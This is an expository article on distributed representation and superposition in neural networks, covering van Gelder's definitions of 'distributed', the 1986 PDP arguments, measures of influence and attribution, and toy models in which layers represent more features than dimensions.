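# Distributed representation, superposition and the measurement of influence in neural networks

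## What it means for a network to represent and remember something

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by weighted connections. Some networks model nervous tissue; others are programs that recognise images or write text. In a distributed representation, a network encodes an item, such as a word or a face, as a pattern of activity over many units, and the same units usually take part in the patterns for many other items. Psychologists and computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to explain human memory, and it now shapes research on how language models store what they have learned. When many items share the same units and connections, it is not obvious how much any one unit, memory or past experience contributes to what the network does. In some networks this contribution can be calculated as a single number, but in others no single number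 is the right measure.

### Units, weights and activation functions

Each unit carries a number, its activation, and each connection carries another, its weight. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the typical rule for the influence of a unit i on a unit u:

influence of i on u = (activation of i) × (weight from i to u)

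A unit with an activation of 1, connected to unit u by a weight of 0.02, has an influence of 0.02 on u. If several units feed into u, its net input is the sum of their influences.

The activation function of u determines its output from its net input. A step function imposes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, a net input of 0.7 sets the unit to 1, and a net input of 0.2 leaves it at 0. A sigmoid function replaces the step with a smooth S-shaped rise. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive net input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

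Most networks arrange their units in layers, each feeding the next. Two fully connected layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, so it helps to treat a layer as a whole. The activations of a layer, listed in a fixed order, form its activation vector. The net input of a unit in the next layer is the sum of that vector's entries, each multiplied by the matching weight. This sum is called the dot product of the activations and the weights. For activations (1, 2) and weights (0.5, −0.1), it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

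A vector is also an arrow in a space with one axis per unit. The axes are all at right angles to each other, and two arrows at right angles have a dot product of zero. Bau's class notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), use this picture to explain why some researchers look beyond single units. The vectors that researchers find for apparently independent properties often do not line up with any single axis, and often are not at right angles to each other. So the component whose influence we want to measure may be a single unit or a direction that mixes many units.

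Computing the dot product for every unit in the next layer is the same as multiplying the activation vector a by a matrix of weights, W. This operation is linear, so W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, and doubling a doubles Wa. When two patterns are presented together, the net inputs are therefore the sum of those each pattern would have produced alone.

Activation functions break the rule that the separate effects of inputs add up to their joint effect. For example, a unit with a threshold of 1.5 and two inputs of weight 1 computes the logical AND. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that neuron-like units could compute logical functions of this kind. Either input alone leaves the unit at 0, but both together set it to 1, so the separate effects add up to less than the joint effect. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the unit computes OR. Each input alone then produces 1, and both together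 still produce only 1, so the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect.

### Passing activity and lasting weights

A network can hold content in its activations and in its connections. According to *A General Framework for Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland, 1986), the pattern of activation captures what a system is representing at a given moment, while the pattern of connections constitutes what it knows. A conventional computer retrieves each item from the address where it is stored. In the networks described in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere, but the weights allow the network to produce it again.

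McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, had already built a model of memory on this basis. Every unit in it connects to every other, and activations range from −1 to +1. When an outside input arrives, activity circulates for 50 cycles, by which time it has settled. The weights then change so that the input each unit receives from the other units moves closer to the input it receives from outside. Later, when only a fragment of the pattern arrives, the other units can supply the rest. This set of weight changes is the memory trace of the event, which neuroscientists also call an engram, and it contains no copy of the pattern. Each trace is spread over many connections, and the traces of separate events overlap in the same weights.

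Activity and weights can differ in how distributed they are, and confusing them has caused disputes. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that the brain might dedicate neurons to single familiar things. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), replied that Bowers had confused the two, using an older model of reading as an example. That model has one layer of units for the strokes of letters, one for letters in each position, and one for whole words. The word TIME activates four letter units, each of which also serves other words, so the activity for TIME is distributed at that layer. But the knowledge that TIME is a word is stored in the connections of a single word unit, so deleting that unit removes the knowledge from the model.

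The same example shows that "local" and "distributed" are relative terms. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words. It can also be hard to tell from recorded activity which kind of code a network uses. In the reading model, the input BLUR also partly activates the unit for BLUE, so an observer who saw several active units might mistake a local code for a distributed one.

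### The 1986 case for distributed codes

A local code assigns one unit to each item, which is the obvious way to build a network by hand and makes the result easy to interpret. Hinton and colleagues contrasted this with distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. They saw it as a way to implement more abstract theories of thought in parallel hardware, not as a rival to those theories. They argued that it would provide useful properties that local codes needed extra machinery to get.

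A distributed memory can recall an item from partial cues. People can name someone from a description such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician", even if part of it is wrong. In a distributed memory, the description activates some of the units in a pattern, and their connections drive the other units until the network settles into a stable state. Each connection acts as a weak rule of inference from one small property to another, and the stable state violates few of these rules. However, a pattern may be stable either because the network was once exposed to it or because several other stored patterns happen to support it. Hinton and colleagues accepted this flaw as true to human memory, in which a confabulation may feel the same as a genuine memory.

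Another hope was that distributed representations would help networks generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's estimate for gorillas rises too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, corrections weaken the link from the units common to all apes. The estimate for gorillas falls, and the network treats a liking for onions as peculiar to chimpanzees. A local network, with one unit for each kind of ape, would need some further process to generalise in this way, such as activation that spreads to neighbouring concepts. Hinton and colleagues conceded that once a local network has such a process, the two schemes are hard to distinguish clearly.

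They used a simulation to demonstrate damage tolerance. A network with 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 units for elements of meaning learned to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings, and was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable without destroying any. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word. The network had enough middle units for a local code, with one unit per word. Removing a unit would then have destroyed one word, causing errors in 5% of tests if all words came up equally often, compared with 1.4% for the distributed version.

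A second kind of damage, noise added to the connections, cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining then raised accuracy much faster than the original training had from the same level. Words left out of the retraining also improved, even though the pairings between strings and meanings were random. This happened because every weight helps to encode every word, so repairing the weights for some words also removes noise from the others.

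They also argued that distributed representations can be more efficient, for example in encoding the position of a dot in space. Each of n units has a zone and fires when the dot lies within it. If the zones are small and do not overlap, one unit fires at a time, and the accuracy in a space of k dimensions grows only with the kth root of n. If the zones are large and overlap, the combination of active units is far more specific than any one of them, and the accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where r is the radius of a zone. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. This works only while few dots are present at once, because when dots are crowded together each zone contains several, and the pattern of active units no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another.

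These benefits do not all have the same source. Surviving the loss of a unit requires only some redundancy, and Plaut and McClelland note that most theories with dedicated units already assume several copies of each. But what a network learns about chimpanzees can extend to gorillas only if the two use some of the same connections. Likewise, the words that recovered without practice had to share connections with the practised ones. This overlap causes interference when the items are unrelated. Making their patterns orthogonal would prevent the interference, but it would also prevent useful generalisation.

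### Three questions about influence

"How much did this contribute?" can be a question about a unit or direction, a stored item, or a past experience. The three questions are easy to confuse because, in a distributed network, they all depend on the same weights.

A unit or direction can be measured by how much it contributes to an output with the network's current weights. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this component attribution and describes a common way to measure it. Researchers run the network normally, run it again on a corrupted input, and then repeat the corrupted run with one component restored to its activation from the normal run. The component's score is how much this restores the correct output.

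A different question for stored items is how much of a recalled pattern comes from its own trace and how much from everything else in the weights. In the confabulations above, which are the extreme case, the recalled pattern has no trace of its own. Zhang and colleagues divide attribution into input features, training data and internal components, but a stored item does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is not a part of the network in the way a unit is, or the event that stored it.

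The third question is about the event, which in a trained model is a training example. The most direct way to answer it is to train the network again without the example and see what changes. Zhang and colleagues call this leave-one-out attribution. Retraining for every example takes a lot of computation, so many methods estimate the answer from the trained network instead.

The trace an experience leaves in a weight can differ in size from the effect the experience has on the weight's final value. Under the delta rule, a standard learning rule, a weight changes by the learning rate times the input activation times the error, which is the desired output minus the actual one. For example, a single weight starts at 0, with an input of 1, a desired output of 1, a learning rate of 0.5, and an output equal to the weight times the input. The first lesson raises the weight to 0.5. In a second, identical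 lesson, the error is only 0.5, so the weight rises by 0.25 to 0.75. The trace of the first lesson is the 0.5 it added. But without the first lesson, the second would have added 0.5, and the final weight would be 0.5 instead of 0.75. The first lesson therefore made a difference of 0.25, half the size of its trace. Hebb's rule, an older one, changes a weight by the learning rate times the activations of the two connected units and ignores the error. If the teacher sets both activations, each lesson adds the same amount whatever came before, so its trace equals the difference it makes.

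Recent work on language models connects training examples to the components they help form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training samples produce an induction head, a part of a language model that continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. They studied openly available Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. When they blocked learning from the samples with the highest estimated influence, at most 10% of the total, the heads appeared late or more weakly. Blocking the same number of random samples had a negligible effect. Yet the altered models eventually reached similar scores, and the heads still made some progress when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples. The chosen samples thus clearly influenced when the heads formed, but had little influence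 on whether they formed. Chen and colleagues trace training influence to a particular unit or head, while *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces it to a learned rule-like summary of a model's behaviour. An example that matters for one may not matter equally for the other.

None of the three questions has a general answer for "distributed" networks, because the word covers two different properties. An item can be spread over many units, and each unit can serve many items. The 1986 definition requires both, but the philosopher Tim van Gelder later defined them separately. The companion chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues uses the term differently, for codes whose units stand for small features and only the whole pattern stands for a concept. If an item is spread over units that nothing else uses, removing those units removes only that item. If items share units or weights, changing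 one of those units or weights may disturb several items. How much of the total effect belongs to each item then depends on how the items combine. If their effects add, it may be possible to subtract one item and leave the others unchanged, but if they combine like the inputs to an AND unit, their separate shares need not add up to their joint effect.

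## Spread over many units, or sharing the same units

Tim van Gelder surveyed the uses of the word "distributed" in *What Is the 'D' in 'PDP'?* (1991). PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the name Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues gave to their approach. Van Gelder considered extension, coarse coding and superposition, and argued that only superposition identifies a distinct kind of representation. Michael Dawson discusses the survey in *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a section of his textbook *Mind, Body, World* (2013).

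### Three meanings of "distributed"

An item is extended if several units represent it together. Dawson notes that people usually have this sense of "distributed" in mind when they say that distributed networks survive damage. But extension rules out very little, since even a printed letter is spread over many specks of ink. Stephen Kosslyn and other psychologists hold that the brain forms mental images on areas of cortex laid out like a map. An image of a dog would then cover many neurons, but it would be odd to call it distributed in the sense that connectionists (researchers who model the mind with neural networks) intend.

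Coarse coding is extension with broadly tuned units whose zones overlap, as in the 1986 scheme for encoding the position of a dot. Each active unit indicates that the dot is somewhere inside its zone, and the intersection of these zones, as in a Venn diagram, gives a more exact position. Here too Dawson finds examples outside neural networks. Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of how people reason about syllogisms also works by intersecting sets, and it belongs to the classical tradition, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules.

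Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. In a network, these resources may be units or weights. Different items may be "stored as patterns of activity over the same set of units", or one set of connections may hold several associations.

Van Gelder argues for superposition on the grounds that a useful definition must cover the standard examples and also exclude a good deal. Extension covers the examples but also admits pictures and print. Superposition excludes both, because each word on a printed page has its own place and each part of a pictured scene has its own part of the surface. It still covers nearly all the standard examples, which van Gelder drew from brain science, psychology, optics and connectionism. His doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had already gone further, concluding that distributed schemes are incompatible with both symbolic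 and pictorial ones, as cognitive scientists usually define them.

The dissertation also describes superposition more strictly, as a single state of the system representing many contents at once. Weights easily meet this condition, because a network has only one set of weights at a time and everything it has learned is in them. Activity may not meet it, because a layer can represent a cat at one moment and a dog at the next, using the same units but in different states. This report counts both cases as superposition, but several items have to be recovered from one total only when they share a single state.

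### Counting units and items

To apply these ideas to a particular network, we need a rule for when a unit takes part in representing an item. A simple rule is that a unit takes part if its activity in the item's pattern differs from its resting value of 0. For storage, a weight takes part, and so belongs to the item's memory trace, if learning the item changed it.

Let e be the number of units that help represent a given item, and l the number of items that a given unit helps represent. An item is extended if e > 1, and a unit is shared if l > 1. Two items are superposed to the extent that they share units. The same definitions apply with weights in place of units.

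These numbers are linked. Adding up e over all the items counts every pairing of an item with a unit, and so does adding up l over all the units. The totals must be equal, which gives:

average l = (number of items × average e) / (number of units)

Six units can represent two items of three units each without sharing, an average of one item per unit. A third item of the same size raises the average to 1.5, so at least one unit must represent more than one item. Spreading an item over many units (extension) is different from representing several items on the same units (superposition), but a small layer cannot hold many extended items without superposing them.

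The counts assume we know which items the network represents. The philosopher Stephen Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that connectionists made claims about representation without explaining what they meant by it. For instance, if a pattern changes gradually during training, it is unclear when it begins to represent anything. Counting does not settle this, and it gives a definite result only once somebody has decided on the list of items.

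### What is lost with one unit

The table applies the definitions to some small cases. The items are A and B, except in the map and the hologram, where they are the parts of a scene.

| Case | Extended? | Superposed? | Effect of losing one unit or one small area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on unit 1, B on unit 2 | No | No | One item disappears; the other is intact |
| A copied on units 1 to 3, B on units 4 to 6 | Yes | No | One item loses one of three copies; the other is intact |
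| A single unit that responds to A and to B | No | Yes | Both items disappear |
| A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1) on the same two units | Yes | Yes | Both patterns change |
| A map or mental image | Yes, as a whole | No | One part of the scene disappears |
| A hologram | Yes | Yes | The whole scene remains, with less detail |

Suppose each item has three copies and the readout averages the units assigned to A. Losing one of those units lowers the result from 1 to 2/3, which is still easy to tell from 0, and does not change B. This protection comes from the copying, and extension without redundancy may give none. For example, five units, each set to +1 or −1, can encode the 26 letters of the alphabet. They have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, so each letter can have its own, extended over all five units. If one unit fails, the other four have only 16 patterns. At least 10 of those must then stand for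 two letters each, so at least 20 of the 26 letters become ambiguous. Conventional software is similarly fragile. Kanerva (1997), who argued for fully distributed codes, pointed out that one incorrect bit can wreck a good program.

The two-unit case is more complicated than the table suggests. Suppose first that exactly one of the items is present. Both units take part in both items with equal strength, but only unit 2 distinguishes A from B. If unit 2 fails, unit 1 has an activation of 1 for either item, so A and B can't be told apart. If unit 1 fails instead, they can, because unit 2 has an activation of 1 for A and −1 for B.

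Now suppose that both items may be present, A with strength a and B with strength b, and that their patterns add. Unit 1 holds a + b and unit 2 holds a − b. Half the sum of the two activations gives a, and half their difference gives b. The readout now needs both units. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 produce activations of 4 and 2, but without unit 2, the remaining 4 could equally have come from strengths of 2 and 2. The importance of unit 1 therefore depends on the task. The readout can do without it when telling which of the two items is present, but needs it to tell how strong each one is.

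An inactive unit may still matter. In the same example, if A and B are both present with strength 1, unit 1 has an activation of 2 and unit 2 has an activation of 0. The 0 means that the two strengths are equal, but someone who recorded only this moment might conclude that unit 2 had nothing to do with either item.

A map spreads a town over a whole sheet of paper, but each street occupies one place, so a hole removes only the streets that were there. The map is therefore extended as a representation of the town but much more local as a representation of any one street. If damage removed a small patch of the cortex on which they form, the mental images that Kosslyn describes would similarly lose only the parts formed there.

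A hologram records, on a photographic plate, the interference between light from an object and a second beam. Light from each visible point of the object reaches practically every part of the plate, so every patch carries some information about the whole scene. A broken piece can still show the scene, though with less detail and from fewer angles. In the 1980s, the hologram was the standard image for an extreme view of the brain. Feldman's *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) contrasted a "fully distributed, holographic" memory with the opposite extreme, one neuron for each concept.

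Van Gelder's later reference entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, lists equipotentiality, the ability of any part to stand in for the whole, as a separate notion. The small cases support this distinction. Three copies of A are equipotential, since each unit is enough to identify A, but they are not superposed, while the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are superposed but not equipotential. A hologram has both properties, which may be why it is a tempting but misleading model for distributed memory in general.

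Items can share weights or use separate ones, just as they can with units. Suppose an output unit should produce 3 for item A and 1 for item B. If A is the input pattern (1, 1) and B is (1, −1), weights of 2 and 1 give these outputs, because 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Cutting the second connection changes both outputs to 2. If A and B instead use separate input units, with patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the right weights are 3 and 1. Cutting the second connection then reduces the output for B to 0 and leaves the output for A at 3.

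### Why sharing comes in degrees

Van Gelder recognised that superposition comes in degrees, since two items may share some resources and not others. For example, when two five-letter words cross once in a crossword, they fill nine squares and share one. Erasing the shared letter damages both words, while erasing any other letter damages only one. *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (2018) uses the crossword to define distributed representation, and on that definition any sharing of this kind is enough. The shared square relates the words but makes them dependent on each other, because nobody can change that letter in one word without changing it in the other. Van Gelder's dissertation requires much more sharing, with many contents in the same state. One could express the range between these two standards as a fraction, the number of shared units divided by the number that at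 least one of the items uses. This is 1/9 for the crossword, 0 for the separate copies and 1 for the two-unit code.

The fraction depends on what one counts as a resource. The separate copies of A and B share no units, but they share a layer, so removing the whole layer would destroy both. In the five-unit alphabet, two letters that take turns on the same five units share all of them, whereas letters in different positions of a written name share none, because each position has its own five units.

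Items can also share units without sharing weights. In the last example, A and B use separate input units that send activity to the same output unit through different connections. Losing the output unit ruins both associations, while losing one of the connections ruins only one. In an ordinary network, items that share a weight must also share the two units it connects. Many image-recognition networks are an exception because they apply the same weights at every position in the image, so objects in different places can use the same weights but different units. Sharing units is therefore weaker evidence of entangled storage than sharing weights.

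The answer depends just as much on what one counts as an item. In a 2023 note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah takes up some codes for coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had devised in 1989. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which make 16 coloured shapes:

- A local code needs 16 units, one for each coloured shape.
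- A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square activates the "green" unit and the "square" unit.
- A dense code needs only four on-or-off units, because they have 2⁴ = 16 patterns and each coloured shape can have its own.

Olah argues that these codes differ in two ways, which he calls composition and superposition, rather than lying on a single scale from local to distributed. In the compositional code, each coloured shape is extended over two units, and the "green" unit helps represent four coloured shapes, so by van Gelder's definition the coloured shapes are partly superposed. But if we take the colours and shapes as the items, the code is neither extended nor superposed, because each colour and each shape has its own unit.

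In the local code, a later unit can respond to any chosen set of coloured shapes, such as black circles and white triangles, by having positive weights from the units that represent them. The compositional code does not allow this, and it also cannot distinguish some combinations, since a red circle with a blue square activates the same four units as a red square with a blue circle. The dense code is the most restrictive, because a weighted sum of its four units cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes.

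According to Olah, composition and superposition compete for the same set of possible states. A layer of m on-or-off units has 2^m states. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2^n states to represent them all, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item is ever present, each state can represent a different item. Ten units could thus represent 10 freely combined features or 1,024 items that never occur together, but recovering the items in the second case requires a nonlinear readout. It is therefore misleading to credit "distributed representation" in general with both easy generalisation and the need for few units, because these benefits come from different uses of the same units. Codes that combine the two uses are possible if few features are present at a time.

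Recordings from real brains raise the same question about items. In the experiments behind the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", the cell also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, who acted with Aniston in the sitcom *Friends*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) treats this as evidence that single neurons represent several concepts. That reading is reasonable, but the cell might instead represent one broader concept, such as the cast of the programme, and its responses to the two actresses cannot show which is right. A response to something unrelated would be better evidence that several concepts share the cell.

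Sometimes an item does not even have a fixed pattern. Stich describes two examples from the work of the philosopher Andy Clark. In a network by Paul Smolensky, the representation of coffee varies with the scene it appears in. Jeffrey Elman's network, which predicts the next word in a sentence, has a separate internal representation for every occurrence of a word. We can still count the units that represent coffee in one scene, but the count may differ in another.

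### Attempts at a measure

Researchers have often called a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) distributed without measuring how distributed it was. Antony Browne proposed a method for measuring extendedness and superposition in hidden layers. It applies to feed-forward networks (those in which activity passes in one direction) with binary inputs. Binary inputs make the problem more manageable because each one is either on or off and can serve as an item. The method has no such ready-made list of items for a network with continuous inputs.

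More recent measures usually concern a narrower kind of superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which looks for neurons that represent particular features in language models, uses the term to mean that an activation vector represents more features than it has dimensions. "Feature superposition" is a clearer name for this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes it as a subtype of distributed representation, whereas van Gelder took superposition in his own, wider sense to be the essence of distribution. The two-unit code has superposition only in van Gelder's sense, because its items share both units but don't outnumber the dimensions.

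A measure from *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) makes the difference visible in numbers. Put the direction of each feature in a column of a matrix W. The measure is the sum of the squares of all the entries, divided by the number of hidden dimensions, n:

Φ = ‖W‖² / n

If two features have length 1 and each has its own unit, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), then Φ = 2/2 = 1. If both are spread over the same two units, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), Φ is still 1. Adding a third feature of length 1 raises Φ to 1.5. Φ therefore increases with the number of features per unit but doesn't depend on whether features share units. It also depends on the features' lengths, since doubling every entry of W multiplies Φ by four without adding a feature. A high Φ is informative only if the features have roughly similar lengths.

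These properties also require different evidence. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a researcher can show that a feature is extended by studying that feature alone, whether it uses two to five neurons, 10–20% of a layer, or the whole layer. Studying one neuron can likewise show that it responds to several features. But conclusive evidence of feature superposition requires finding more features than there are neurons.

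### Shared parts in symbolic systems

Dawson accepts van Gelder's definition of distributed representation for the sake of argument, but objects that superposition still does not separate connectionist theories from classical ones. In one well-known connectionist model, most units stand for features, and a concept is a set of features. Two concepts with a feature in common share its unit. But many classical theories also describe concepts as sets of features, so their concepts overlap in the same way. Concepts also overlap in semantic networks, which represent knowledge as labelled nodes joined by links. If "canary" and "robin" are both linked to "bird", both depend on whatever is stored there. The crossword is an even simpler example, since its shared squares contain ordinary letters.

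One reply is to insist on the stricter definition from van Gelder's dissertation, which excludes feature lists. The lists for canaries and robins overlap, but they remain separate, and no single state represents both in full. The definition also excludes many networks in which items share only some of their units, and these are among the cases that people most often call distributed.

Andy Clark's *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) offers a better reply. Clark argues that connectionist systems differ from classical ones in their superposed storage. He concedes that classical systems also break concepts into small features, and that classical programs such as ID3, which builds decision trees from examples, also learn from statistics. He says the difference may not show while a system is solving the problem it was trained on, but it does show during learning and when the system later has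 to learn something else.

Tests of performance alone seem to be poor evidence. Stich cites a review by Brian McLaughlin and Ted Warfield, who found that classical pattern-recognition programs were about as accurate as neural networks and learned much faster. The programs also lost accuracy gradually as conditions worsened, which connectionists had presented as a special strength of neural networks.

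The difference is clearer when a system learns something new. Suppose a semantic network stores the fact that birds can fly, and somebody adds that ostriches cannot. The exception goes on the "ostrich" node, and nothing about canaries changes. In a neural network with superposed weights, correcting the answer for ostriches alters weights that also produce the answer for canaries, and further training may be needed to keep that answer right. Editing the semantic network can have side effects too, because a change to the "bird" node changes what the system infers about every bird. But the "bird" node records that birds can fly, and the programmer can see which conclusions depend on that fact, whereas a superposed weight need not record any one fact.

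This largely answers Dawson, but it does not justify a neat division between the two schools. A neural network with one unit for each feature shares parts much as a feature list does. Superposition distinguishes one way of storing information from others, and connectionists have used more than one. Dawson, David Medler and Alan Kingstone found that even the hidden units of a trained network can be fairly local.

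### Whether the essence lies in content

Van Gelder later raised a more basic doubt about his own approach. Extension and superposition both describe how items correspond to resources. In *Distributed vs. local representation* he wrote that defining distribution by this correspondence "may be misguided", and that its essence might be some other property. He referred to the philosopher John Haugeland, who had asked what makes pictures, sentences and perhaps distributed representations different kinds of representation.

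*Haugeland on Representational Genera*, by Martin Roth, explains Haugeland's argument, against the usual view, that kinds of representation differ in what they represent and not only in how they represent it. The sentence "The Earth is round" picks out an object and attributes a property to it, while a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background does neither and presents a pattern of light and dark from one point of view. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be wrong. If distributed representation is a kind in this sense, it should have a characteristic sort of content, and counting shared units would not reveal what that content is.

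Much here depends on the meaning of "content", which Haugeland used for the object as the representation presents it. This definition makes the manner of representing part of the content. One reader who commented on Roth's summary objected that a picture and a sentence can refer to the same object and its properties. Another proposed a continuum from full-scale models to sentences, with photographs, maps and graphs in between. Such a continuum would make the difference look more like one of format than of content.

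Haugeland's proposal bears much more on whether distributed representations form a natural kind than on influence. If two items depend on the same weight, a change to that weight can affect both, whether their contents resemble sentences, pictures or neither.

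## More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) established the narrower sense of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They assume a linear encoding, in which every feature has its own direction in activation space and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which produces crosstalk.

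The two-unit code A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1), which is superposed only in van Gelder's sense, avoids this crosstalk because A and B are at right angles (their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0). Rotating the axes by 45° would give each item its own axis. Rotation changes which units respond to which features, but not the angles between features. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines superposition by the directions of features rather than the responses of units.

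### Three features in a plane

Three features, A, B and C, can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The readout for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, followed by ReLU.

| Features present | Dot products for A, B, C | After ReLU | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
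| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When A is alone, the crosstalk in the other two readouts is negative, so ReLU removes it. When A and B are both present, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, and ReLU cannot correct this. When all three are present, their directions cancel. The activation vector is then the same as when none is present, so no readout of any kind can tell the two cases apart.

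A different nonlinear readout can handle two features at once. It subtracts the lowest of the three dot products from all of them and divides by 1.5, which turns (0.5, 0.5, −1) into (1, 1, 0). This works for any positive strengths as long as at least one of the three features is absent. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates the same limit with red, green and blue as the three directions. A dark red made of only one third red maps to the same point as a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If no colour in the palette mixes all three, every colour has its own point.

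This arrangement pays when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has strength 1. One option is to give A and B a dimension each and drop C, so that its readout is always 0. The expected squared error is then p. If all three share the plane and use the ReLU readout, the squared error is 0.5 when exactly two are present and 3 when all three are, which gives:

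expected error = 3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

For p = 0.1 this is 0.0165, compared with 0.1 for dropping C. For p = 0.5 it is 0.5625, slightly worse than the 0.5 for dropping C. Dropping a feature causes error every time that feature occurs, whereas sharing causes error only when features occur together. As features become rarer, the chance of their occurring together falls much faster than the chance of each occurring.

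The nonlinear step is essential. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two features share one dimension and one raises the activation by 1 while the other lowers it by 1. With ReLU, the readout is right unless both features are present, so it explains nearly all the variance of rare features. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations fitted to detect a property) can therefore do badly on a feature that the layer represents well.

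### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements by itself. Their toy model receives a list x of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The model compresses the list into m dimensions and tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the transpose of W reads the features out. The bias b can be slightly negative, which removes small positive crosstalk but also lowers the true values. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error of each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

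With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without ReLU always represented the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. The version with ReLU did the same when features were usually present. As they became sparser, it represented more of them, at first by placing less important features in opposite pairs. It switched between strategies abruptly. The researchers also trained models with two features and one dimension, varying how important the second feature was relative to the first. These models either ignored the second feature, represented the two as an opposite pair, or represented only the second, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

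To measure how much room a feature gets, they defined its dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. Each feature in the 120° arrangement has D = 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three values add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/2. Both items in the two-unit code have D = 1, so this measure distinguishes the two senses of superposition, which a count of shared units does not.

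In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values of feature dimensionality (D) clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this pattern was partly an artifact of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues report that other training objectives and correlated features produce other shapes. D describes only the geometry of the feature directions, so a particular readout can recover a feature badly even when its D is fairly high.

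Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. All the features were equally important and equally common, yet in narrow layers some had substantial directions and the rest had almost none. As the layer widened, the represented group grew until it included every feature. At every width the model represented more features than it had dimensions. Leaving a feature out adds the same error at any width, while the crosstalk from including it falls as the layer widens, so beyond some critical width the total error is lowest when all the features are included. Guo and colleagues found that this width grows roughly as k log(n/k) for n features with k active on average. When some features were more common than others, the model included the common ones first.

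Crosstalk that is harmless on ordinary inputs can become harmful if someone designs an input to exploit it. A small change to the input can activate many overlapping features at once, so their contributions to one readout add up. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their model became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes.

### Composition and superposition

Olah, who also worked on the toy model, classes Thorpe's eight-unit code for coloured shapes as composition and the four-unit code as maximal superposition. Another code, which Thorpe called semi-distributed, mixes the two strategies. For example, units A and B together might mean green, while D and E together mean square. Colours share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape. Colours can share units because an object has only one colour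 at a time. The code never has to represent green and red together, so it can use the patterns that would have meant "green and red" for something else. "Green" is then a direction across two units, neither of which means green alone.

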